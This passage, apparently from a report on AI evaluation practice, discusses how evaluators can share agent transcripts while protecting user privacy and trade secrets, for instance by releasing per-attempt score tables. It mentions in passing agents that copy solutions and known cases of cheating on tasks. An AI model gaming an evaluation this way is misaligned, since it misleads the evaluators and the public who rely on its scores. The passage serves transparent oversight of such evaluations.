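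Transcripts from real users can contain names, messages and company data. Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising such material or giving only independent evaluators access to it. Removing names usually does little harm to a review, but removing answers or tool outputs can erase the evidence that an agent copied a solution, so restricting access is better than heavy editing in those cases.

Trade secrets are the hardest concern to assess from outside. A developer may have good reason to hide a model's full reasoning or its scaffold design, since competitors could learn from them, but it can also use confidentiality to avoid scrutiny. An independent evaluator with full access can reduce this problem if it chooses which transcripts to read and can publish its conclusions without the developer's consent.

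Evaluators that can't release transcripts can still publish a table with one row per attempt, giving an anonymous task number, the model, the original score, any flag and the human verdict. METR already releases its analysis code and raw data for its time-horizon estimates. With such a table, outsiders could recalculate the score however they chose to count the known cases of cheating, without seeing any answers, though they couldn't discover new kinds of cheating.
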